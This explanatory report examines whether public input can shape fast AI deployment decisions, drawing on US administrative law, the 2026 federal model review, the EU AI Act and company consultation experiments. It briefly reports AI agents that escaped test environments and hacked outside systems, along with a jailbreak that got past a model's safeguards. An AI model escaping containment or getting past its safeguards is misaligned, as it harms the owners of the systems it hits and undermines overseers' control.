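# Can public input be meaningful when AI deployment decisions must be fast?

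## What would make public input meaningful in a fast decision?

Public participation means giving people outside an institution a part in its decisions. With artificial intelligence, the decisions that affect outsiders most directly are deployment decisions, in which a company, regulator or public agency releases a system, permits its use or puts it into service. The affected public is everyone who bears the effects of a deployment, including people who never bought or chose the system. Gilman's *Democratizing AI* describes the case of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, where in 2019 the landlord told tenants that facial recognition would replace their keys. The tenants, who were not the system's customers, protested, hired lawyers and filed a complaint, and the landlord eventually dropped the plan.

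Those tenants had time to organize. A company may decide on a release in days or weeks, while a public consultation usually takes months. The difficulty is giving people real influence in the shorter period. Several existing procedures are relevant to this problem.

Under notice-and-comment, a US agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments during a set comment period and must respond to the significant ones. A good-cause exception lets the agency skip those steps when they are impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

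A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who learn about an issue and make recommendations. Large mini-publics, called citizens' assemblies, usually meet over several days or weekends.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant an emergency use authorization, which temporarily allows the use of a medical product on less evidence than full approval requires. The FDA sometimes consults an advisory committee first. These committees are panels of outside experts that often meet in public, and their advice is not binding.

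### Who decides, and how fast

The fastest decisions are a company's decisions to release a model. Its executives often make them within days or weeks, and even the US federal review of advanced models allows only 30 days.

A regulator deciding on a permit for a robotaxi fleet, for example, is ruling on someone else's application. The decision tends to take weeks or months, and the delay burdens the applicant.

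Adoption by a public agency looks slower, since a police department or child-welfare office can spend many months on a purchase. But the choice that matters may come early, when staff write the specification and pick a vendor. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that the public must therefore take part in commissioning and procuring city AI, not only give feedback once the system is running. Pandey and Saxena (2026) make a similar point in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* about a tool that scores families for child-welfare investigators in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They argue that during procurement and design, before any engagement began, officials had already narrowed what the community could influence.

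Governments writing the rules are the slowest, taking months or years, but this gives them time to get public input. If the public has already helped decide what conditions every robotaxi permit must carry, there is less left to ask when an application comes in.

Most participatory AI projects have involved people at stages other than deployment. Of the 131 projects mapped in *Voices in the Loop* (2026), 85 involved people in formulating the problem and 33 involved them at deployment, with some projects counted at several stages. Six were public consultations. Because the map covers documented projects, 39 of them led by communities, it may well give too favorable a picture of the field. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites research, based partly on interviews with practitioners, in which most participatory efforts came after developers had made the core architectural decisions.

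### Where the hurry comes from

A deployment decision can be urgent because of a present danger, because people lose benefits while they wait, because of competition, or because the decision-maker set a deadline. Some of these reasons justify haste better than others. US courts have been separating good grounds for haste from bad ones for decades, since agencies keep invoking the good-cause exception, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) collects the rulings. This case law applies to federal rulemaking, not to a company's launch or a city's purchase, but much of the reasoning carries over.

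Danger is the strongest ground for skipping public comment. The Federal Aviation Administration could skip comment on helicopter safety rules in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months. Judges want specific evidence like this and have rejected speculation about possible harm. They also look at how the agency used its time. The Supreme Court accepted two months of preparation for an emergency Covid-19 rule, while an aviation regulator that waited two years before issuing emergency rules lost. With AI, danger can also be a reason to restrict a system quickly, rather than deploy it quickly, if the system is hurting people.

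Benefits lost by waiting are harder to judge. If a tool would catch cancers that doctors now miss, a month's delay harms patients just as a danger would, and whoever asks for haste can estimate how many. But many lost benefits are only commercial, and courts have been strict about those. When the Environmental Protection Agency skipped public comment to relieve a company of a compliance burden sooner, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, objected that the agency could then use the same excuse whenever a manufacturer found a rule expensive. The same court accepted haste when the finances of the federal employees' health insurance program were at risk, and again when poultry producers faced disruption and consumers faced shortages. In both cases, an unexpected court ruling had forced the agency to act.

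Competition alone also doesn't justify skipping consultation. A company that has rivals today will still have them next year, so the same excuse would apply to every decision. The better argument is that a less careful developer or a hostile government will deploy first. That is a claim about danger, and anyone who makes it can document it as they would any other danger.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a statutory deadline does not by itself excuse an agency from seeking public input, although a tight one combined with a staff of three once did. A launch date that a company set for itself is a weaker excuse, because the company can move it. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes decisions that need rapid central action from those that only seem urgent to technical staff who want to get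 on with them.

Public input is also difficult to seek when the announcement itself would cause harm. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, a court let a federal agency impose price controls without warning because notice of a freeze could have set off a rush to raise prices. A consultation that had to disclose an unrepaired security hole in a model would raise the same problem. Courts have asked for evidence of this kind of harm too. They rejected a claim that developers would rush damaging projects through before stricter permit rules took effect, because the agency had no evidence that they would or could.

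The Administrative Conference of the United States, in *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), advises agencies that skip the comment period to consider holding listening sessions and doing targeted outreach before issuing a rule, and inviting comments afterwards. It thinks that skipping public engagement entirely rarely makes sense, even when an agency has good reason to act quickly.

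The English Court of Appeal went further in a case from the first Covid-19 lockdown. The education secretary had relaxed ten sets of rules protecting children in care, and the changes took effect the day after he laid them before Parliament. His department had asked local authorities and service providers for their views, but not the Children's Commissioner or any other body representing the children. The High Court excused this because decisions had to be very quick, but the Court of Appeal did not accept that urgency justified hearing only one side. *Challenge upheld to Covid-19 changes to care regime for children* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020) reports the court's reasoning that the department could have emailed the children's representatives just as it had contacted the providers. *Consultation* (Goudie, 2020) quotes the judges' view that the urgency left room for "at least a short informal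 consultation".

### The ladder and the spectrum

Most writing on how much power participation gives citizens goes back to *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein had advised Model Cities, a US federal program for poor neighborhoods, on citizen participation, and thought much so-called participation was an "empty ritual". She defined participation as a redistribution of power and arranged it on eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials set out to educate or cure the people they claim to involve. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. She called these tokenism because citizens may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, citizens can bargain with officials or hold most of the decision-making seats.

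Arnstein's cases are more mixed than her ranking. At a consultation in New Haven, officials presented a proposal that residents had not helped draft and asked for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. A consultation in Denver changed the plan. Planners there wanted to offer consumer education to residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged. The residents pointed out that the same shops gave credit and cashed welfare checks, and the planners agreed to work on new credit institutions instead. Arnstein acknowledged the ladder's limits, writing that the real world might have 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc.

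The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body, proposed a gentler scale in the early 2000s. Its spectrum has five levels, "inform", "consult", "involve", "collaborate" and "empower", each with a promise to the public. At the "inform" level, organizers promise only to keep people informed. At "consult", they also promise to listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input influenced the decision. At "empower", they promise to carry out what the public decides.

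IAP2 treats the different levels as legitimate depending on goals, time frames, resources and the degree of concern, so an official with ten days can pick a modest level and be honest about it. Organizing Engagement's *Spectrum of Public Participation* notes a weakness: the spectrum shows participation only at its best and leaves out what happens when organizers break the promise. According to IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution*, Canadian participants in a current review of the spectrum want stronger promises, and some would reconsider the words "consult" and "empower".

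The Denver case suggests that people without a vote can still influence a decision, and an outsider can check whether they did. Almost anything a company could do in ten days would still be tokenism by Arnstein's measure, which may be right about how much power the public has.

### Five tests

Public input into a deployment decision is meaningful to the extent that it passes these tests:

1. The input arrives while the options are still open.
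2. The people who take part represent the affected public.
3. They have enough information to judge.
4. The decision-maker answers them with reasons.
5. Someone can trace a change in the decision to what they said.

These conditions already exist in law. Under the *Aarhus Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (1998), a treaty on environmental decisions, governments must let the public take part early, "when all options are open". They must also give people a non-technical summary and an outline of the main alternatives, take due account of the outcome, and publish their reasons. English common law has similar requirements, which the UK Supreme Court restated in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014): consulting at a formative stage, explaining the proposal well enough for an intelligent reply, allowing adequate time,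 and conscientiously taking the results into account.

*Moseley* also shows that a long consultation is not necessarily a meaningful one. Haringey, a London borough, had lost part of its central government funding for council tax relief. It published a draft scheme in August 2012 and decided in January 2013, after receiving 1,287 responses. In its consultation document, the council asked residents how to share out a cut in relief, without mentioning that it could instead raise the tax, trim services or draw on reserves. Only about 20 respondents suggested any other way to find the money. The court unanimously declared the consultation unlawful, though it did not order a new one.

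Open calls for comment on AI do worst on representation. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined national consultations in Australia, which received 510 submissions, the United States, which received 326, and Colombia, which received 73. Academics sent more than half of Colombia's submissions. The number of submissions is a poor guide to representation, though, since a couple of dozen well-chosen people can represent a city better than a thousand volunteers. Aaronson and Moreno also found little sign that officials had responded to what the few participants told them, which is a failure to answer with reasons.

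Tracing a change to public input is the hardest of the five. A consultation that confirms a sound plan leaves it unchanged, so one unaltered decision is weak evidence that input has no influence, though twenty in a row are strong evidence. Officials can also earn false credit by holding back a concession and granting it after the consultation. The best safeguard is to publish the draft before the consultation and afterwards mark each change with the comment that prompted it.

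Any checklist of this sort faces an objection from Pandey and Saxena, who read 22 documents on three US deployments, including police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. They argue that agencies record the input that fits their forms and lose the rest, especially demands not to deploy the system. They call this the legibility trap. Three contrasting cases cannot show how common it is, but the mechanism is plausible, and a requirement to document reasons and changes could make it worse. Part of the remedy is to count "do not deploy" among the options that must be open and to require a reasoned answer to anyone who argues for it, though this does not help people who have stopped participating.

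These tests help identify two ways a consultation can fail. The first is rubber-stamping, where the consultation could not have changed the decision. This is certain if no option was open when the input arrived. If options were open on paper, the signs are that the decision-maker does not answer objections and repeatedly changes nothing. The second is poor representation or too little information, in which case the input may change the decision for the worse.

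Stalling is delay from consultation that does more harm than the resulting improvement does good. Identifying it requires comparing the change traced to the input with the harm caused by the wait. A consultation that passes all five tests can still stall if the change was trivial and the wait did serious harm. A consultation can also be both stalling and rubber-stamping, for example if it takes six months, could change nothing, and the wait does any harm. Each can also lead to the other. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Public Participation IS the Ingenuity We Need*, concedes that small, well-resourced groups use participation requirements to block projects that broader communities support, but adds that for people shut out of the early planning, blocking is often one of the few ways left to have influence.

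A hypothetical city housing office wants software that ranks applications for emergency rent help. In one version, it signs the contract and then opens a six-month online consultation. The documents run to 400 pages, in English, and most replies come from software firms and landlords' associations. The office then publishes a count of the comments and switches the system on as planned. This consultation fails every test, and applicants have waited six months without gaining anything from it.

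In the other version, the office has ten days and has not yet signed. It calls 24 randomly chosen recent applicants, pays them for two evenings, and gives them four pages in their own languages setting out three options, including buying nothing. An independent adviser is there to answer questions. The group notices that the software gives a lower ranking to anyone who has missed a call from the office, and several of them explain that their phones get cut off in the same weeks they fall behind on rent. The office drops that factor from the ranking. It refuses a second request, for a caseworker to reread every file, and publicly explains that rereading would double the waiting time. Ten days were enough because the office already had a list of applicants willing to serve and an adviser on call, which had taken most of the previous spring to arrange.

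## Does the public have a say before an advanced AI model is released?

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor the European Union's AI Act requires anyone to consult the public before a company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The company decides, though in the United States federal officials now often influence the decision under a framework that the White House refuses to publish. Several companies have asked ordinary people for advice on how a model should behave, but not on whether or when to release it.

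### The federal review

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the federal review to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review in which the government examines a model before the developer releases it.

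A developer first asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified process that measures the model's cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. They also choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

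The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody a right that a court could enforce. It does not require anyone to invite comments, hold a hearing or publish the framework. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, though people who fear that a model will take their jobs or manipulate their children also have a stake in its release.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days run until the date the developer plans to release the model to the other trusted partners. Public release can come later, although press reports usually say that the 30 days run until then. Last summer, OpenAI gave selected partners access to GPT-5.6 for 13 days before its general release. During those days, outsiders were using the model while the decision to offer it to everyone was still open.

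Companies had some influence over the length of the window. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had pushed for 14. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* reports that Trump called off a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text and did not want to endanger the US lead over China. So the hurry came largely from competition, which is a poor reason for leaving the public out. People outside the industry had no comparable chance to influence the order, since presidents do not have to seek comments on executive orders.

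### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that the government could act quickly without it. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), an August 3 letter from Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner and two other senators, describes the episode. On June 12 the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did not disclose its reason at the time, but it was apparently responding to a narrow jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. The two sides then negotiated in private. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and the department lifted the controls entirely on June 30.

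On the day of that partial restoration, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the launch. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) dates the broad launch to July 9.

A White House official denied to CNBC in July that the White House approves releases. But the same story, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), reported that the administration was choosing which organizations got early access to new models. Companies used to make that choice themselves. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name, and Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, has used nearly the same words.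 They argue that a company can't freely decline a review when the government has just forced a competitor's product off the market. This is plausible, but both June cases came before the framework was finished, and they don't show what would happen to a company that refused a review.

The affected public had no part in either case. The June 12 order did not require notice and comment, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual procedural rules. If the jailbreak was a real danger, acting within hours was defensible. But negotiations took up the next 18 days, and the department could have used that time to hear from hospitals, programmers or foreign employees who had just lost a tool they relied on. The senators complain about unpredictability and warn that customers who cannot count on American models will turn to Chinese ones. They note that one Chinese lab's share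 price roughly doubled after the suspension. That is thin evidence of a lasting shift, but it does suggest that the secrecy and suddenness did some harm.

### The unpublished framework

On August 4 officials briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms on the finished framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details.

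Some of those details leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. A model under government review stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees have limited access to it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

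That last request makes sense for testing, since an early version may behave differently from the one people will use. It also means the review starts after the developer has made most of the important choices. The release date, the first customers, the safeguards and whether to release the model at all are still open, and these are worth asking the public about. But outsiders can't know that a review has begun or what it covers.

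The day before the briefing, the senators wrote to six officials asking for an unclassified account within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their nine questions cover the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so, the officials responsible, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can submit evidence or appeal. None covers how the public could comment. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups came closer to asking for public comment. Its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework and develop it transparently.

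The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies, and then sued. On October 30 the government withheld everything it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), this came to 30 records and 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

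The White House declined to explain the secrecy to Axios, so the official case for it consists mostly of the exemptions the government invoked in the lawsuit, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal deliberations. Hiding the benchmark itself has good practical arguments behind it. Developers who knew the test questions could train a model to pass, and a list of the capabilities that worry the National Security Agency would be useful to hackers.

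This argument does not extend to the rest of the framework, because publishing who conducts a review, how long it lasts and how a company can contest the result would not help hackers. A critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) accepts that officials may have reason to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the program works. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a screening rule, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they face review. The US tax authority similarly keeps its formula for selecting audits secret but publishes the rules that taxpayers must follow. The claim of privileged deliberation is even weaker, because officials had already gone through the document with a room full of companies.

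As in the English case about children in care, officials had dealt with only one side. Smaller developers were among those left out. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that these developers worry customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval.

The administration has since added some outside scrutiny. In September it signed an accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are due to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor may well find problems that a company missed or chose not to disclose, but the company chooses and pays the auditor,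 who does not represent the people a release would affect. There are also doubts about the independence of the government's own testers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI center had to start reporting informally to the White House.

### Proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier models that Congress is considering. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

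Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organizations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against federal standards before any internal or external use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

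Hashim and colleagues mention no public comment period, public hearing or duty to publish a decision in any of the three bills. A newsletter's summary could easily omit such a clause, so this does not prove that the bills contain none. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards (documents describing a model and its tests), independent audits and incident reports among the requirements of the first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July. Published model cards would help people judge a model, but they would not require anyone to consider the public's responses.

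General administrative law would give the public some say. If the SAFE AI Act passed and the Commerce Department issued its safety standards as binding rules, the department would normally have to give notice and take public comment, unless Congress said otherwise. People could then comment on the requirements every model must meet. The MONITOR Act's approvals would generally not require a comment period, because US law treats a license for a particular product as a ruling on one application. A bill can therefore give the government complete control over a release without giving the public any say. The FRONTIER Act may offer less to comment on because it has no binding standards to write.

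Timing involves a similar trade-off. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem, given the speed of AI progress, but the delay also allows ample time for a proper consultation on the standards. The draft gives the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, so the government could still act during a consultation on the permanent rules.

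Trahan has argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Moving the review out of the security agencies would make that easier, but someone would still have to give the public a chance to ask questions, preferably before a model is released.

California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, goes further on publication. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. A report published on launch day is too late to influence that launch, but it may help people who want to challenge the next one.

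### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

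A company does not need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model. It must notify the Commission when a model meets the criteria for "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful models, and must assess and reduce that model's risks. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Most of the technical documentation goes only to regulators and to businesses that build on the model.

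The Act provides no public comment period or public hearing on an individual model. Before the Commission restricts a model, the provider has at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. European lawmakers evidently thought this was enough time for one affected party to make its case, but they gave nobody else the same opportunity. Businesses that build on a model can still file complaints, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk.

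The public had more chance to contribute earlier, when the Commission was working out how to apply the law. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models in 2024 and 2025, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including companies, academics and civil society groups. The code is voluntary, but it shapes how companies assess risk before every release. The participants were mostly organized and well informed, so they were a poor sample of the affected public. But they had months to read drafts and object to them, which no one will have when a particular model is about to launch.

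The Commission's first big cases may concern models that were never released. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The owners of the hacked systems were affected before there was a release on which the public could be consulted.

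### What companies have asked the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented experiment, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They recruited about 1,000 US adults to write rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. They then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own list. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

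The experiment also had a small, traceable effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights, which came from this research. The participants influenced one principle among many, and Anthropic's staff decided which one.

In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications and gave each $100,000 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The teams produced prototypes and findings, but the grants gave them no authority over OpenAI's products. In August 2025 the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses and compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected others.

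Meta's forums were larger. In 2022, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped the company bring together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. A second forum, in 2023, asked about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave, including whether they should act like humans and remember past conversations. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Stanford carefully measured how opinions changed during the discussion, but its results give much less information about what Meta changed afterwards.

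No company asked participants in these exercises whether or when to release a model. The companies asked about model behavior instead, and they had a practical reason to do so besides any wish to keep control. A company can revise its behavior rules at any time, so advice about them is still useful months later, while advice on a launch date is useless after the launch. To get an informed answer about a release, a company would also have to show participants unpublished test results and commercial plans.

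The pattern extends well beyond these three companies. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), by Delgado, Yang, Madaio and colleagues, reviewed 80 participatory AI projects and drew on interviews with researchers and practitioners. Most of the projects consulted people but left the designers in charge, and few let participants help decide whether the system should exist. Here too, published projects are probably more participatory than the field as a whole.

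*Going Public* (2023), by Groves, Peppin, Strait and Brennan of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes obstacles to public participation, based on interviews with people working in commercial AI labs. The interviewees generally thought that participation would make AI more beneficial, but they also called it expensive, worried about exploiting participants, and described scattered efforts by individual teams. Companies had little incentive to be open about what they did. It is also hard to know whom to ask about a general-purpose model, which may be used in a school, a bank or a weapons program, whereas the tenants of a building that is about to install facial recognition are much easier to find.

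Users have sometimes changed a deployment decision by complaining. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were angry, some because they had grown attached to it, and within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get it back. That was faster than a public consultation would usually be. But OpenAI was responding to customers, who could cancel their subscriptions. People who are harmed by a model without using it, such as those who lose work to it or receive fraudulent messages written by it, don't have that leverage.

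### How fixed are release dates?

Recent events make it hard for companies to claim, as a general rule, that a launch date leaves no room for outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted the time for work on security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own research on AI capabilities.

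The pause on releases is the more relevant of these measures because pretraining happens long before a launch. The pause has no fixed end date, and Anthropic adopted it while competing with companies that had made no such promise. The six-week delay to pretraining is still informative because it is longer than the federal review window and pushes back everything that follows. OpenAI accepted 13 days of limited release for GPT-5.6 when the government asked.

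These cases involve only two companies, and both were responding to safety concerns or to a government with the power to hurt them. A company might be much less patient with a panel of randomly chosen citizens. Anthropic could also choose when to pause and can resume at any time, whereas an outside consultation would take that control away. A delay by one company also does little to slow the field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company that fears losing its lead therefore has reason to want any waiting period to apply to its rivals as well.

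## Do public comments change what agencies decide?

Public comments often change US regulations, though usually only in the details. Businesses and technical experts tend to have more success than ordinary people, but their influence depends heavily on the agency and on who opposes them. Several governments have also invited comments on AI policy, but officials had little legal reason to respond, and the effect of those comments is much harder to find.

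### From proposal to courtroom

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the steps of notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency drafts a rule, often over several years, and publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It keeps a docket, a public file of the comments and other documents relevant to the rule. Anyone can send a written comment. When the comment period ends, officials read the comments, sometimes with help from contractors who sort and summarize them, and decide what to change. They then publish the final rule with an explanation that answers the significant comments.

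Agencies don't have to agree with the comments they receive. But *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) reports that since the 1970s, judges have required agencies to give reasons when they reject a comment about a rule's factual or legal basis. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if the reasons are missing or make no sense.

In the 1970s, for example, the FDA required processors to heat smoked fish to a high temperature to prevent botulism. Commenters warned that this would ruin whitefish as a product, and the agency never answered them. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor, partly for that reason. An agency that leaves even one comment unanswered can lose a rule in court, a risk it doesn't run by ignoring an ordinary petition with a million signatures.

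Requiring agencies to respond to comments makes rubber-stamping harder, but it can also cause stalling. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused an air pollution rule because a narrow majority thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to answer one industry concern adequately. The dissenting justices doubted that anyone had raised the concern and thought the agency had answered it anyway. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) expect the decision to encourage companies to raise every objection they can think of, hoping the agency will miss one. They work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, but the decision does give companies that incentive.

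Courts also discourage agencies from making large changes to proposed rules. If nobody could have anticipated the final rule from the proposal, a court can strike it down because the public had no chance to comment on it. An agency that accepts a radical suggestion may therefore have to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

### How often rules change

In a 2020 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, 49 of 52 agency offices reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their rules. Agencies have a reason to say so, but outside researchers also find frequent changes, most of them small. Wagner and colleagues summarize two earlier studies. The political scientist Marissa Golden examined about ten rules and found that most had changed after comments, but the core policy had changed in only one. William West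 interviewed officials about 42 randomly chosen rules and concluded that they avoided fundamental changes because they had already put so much work into the proposals and because such changes might require another comment period.

Agencies may be more responsive when more money is at stake. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, looked at rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy.

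Researchers usually infer the influence of comments by checking whether the rule moved in the direction a commenter wanted between the proposal and the final version. This can overstate the effect of comments, since the agency may have already planned the change or made it under pressure from the White House. It can also understate the effect, because officials who expect an angry response may soften a rule before proposing it. Wagner and colleagues used the agencies' explanations of which comments they had accepted. This method links comments to changes more clearly, but leaves out any comment the agency didn't think worth discussing.

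Changes to a rule's details can still matter a great deal. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once proposed letting builders attach loads such as scaffolding to unfinished concrete structures if the project's engineer or architect approved. Expert witnesses testified that neither was likely to consider structural loads. OSHA changed the rule to require approval from someone qualified in structural design. The basic policy stayed the same, but a building might have collapsed under the original version.

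### Whose comments agencies follow

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), the best-known evidence of business influence, analyzed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence was greater when they sent a larger share of the comments. The rules attracted little public attention, and businesses sent 57% of the comments while public interest groups sent only 6%. Businesses may have less influence when they face organized opposition.

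Wagner and colleagues' results support this. Their study covered 125 rules, issued between the early 1980s and 2009, from three programs: EPA rules requiring manufacturers to test chemicals, OSHA health and safety standards, and Federal Communications Commission (FCC) broadcasting rules.

| | EPA | OSHA | FCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules studied | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Comments from industry | 89% | 66% | 67% |
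| Direction of changes after comments | 91% weakened the rule, where the direction was clear | 51% stricter, 42% looser | About two to one toward less regulation |
| Median comment period | 61 days | 83 days (health), 101 days (safety) | 56 days |

Public interest groups took no part in 31 of the 38 EPA rules. The changes the agency made nearly always helped industry. Yet it rejected 56% of comments and accepted only 24% (the outcome of the rest was unclear), even though hardly anyone opposed the companies. The agency's scientists may have resisted, or the companies may have already won most of what they wanted in earlier negotiations and used the comments to try to get a little more. Wagner and colleagues could not rule out either explanation.

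At OSHA, employers faced organized opponents. At least one labor group commented on 87% of the rules, and academics were unusually active. Most comments came from industry, but slightly more changes tightened the rules than loosened them. In the cases the researchers studied closely, OSHA accepted comments from nonprofits and academics five to ten times as often as it rejected them, while it accepted industry comments about half the time.

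Many FCC rules set one industry against another, but people without much money sometimes won. Two petitions and 13,000 inquiries from people who wanted to run small community radio stations helped persuade the FCC to set aside frequencies for such stations. In later proceedings, the FCC sided with the small stations more often than not, against both the National Association of Broadcasters and National Public Radio.

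These three programs show that the number of comments from each side is a poor guide to who will win. A few unions and professors could compete with hundreds of companies if they took part. But three is a small sample, and all of these rules are at least 17 years old.

However, OSHA's thoroughness took a lot of time. It held hearings where the parties could cross-examine witnesses, then accepted more evidence afterwards. The record for its asbestos rule came to about 55,000 pages. Wagner and colleagues suggest that OSHA may be an agency that "deliberates so thoroughly that it accomplishes very little". The delay leaves workers exposed to dangerous substances for longer. Even in the other two programs, the median comment period was about two months, and agencies generally took about twice as long to prepare a response as to collect comments. That schedule could suit general rules for AI systems,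 but it's far too slow for approving a particular model.

### Mass comment campaigns

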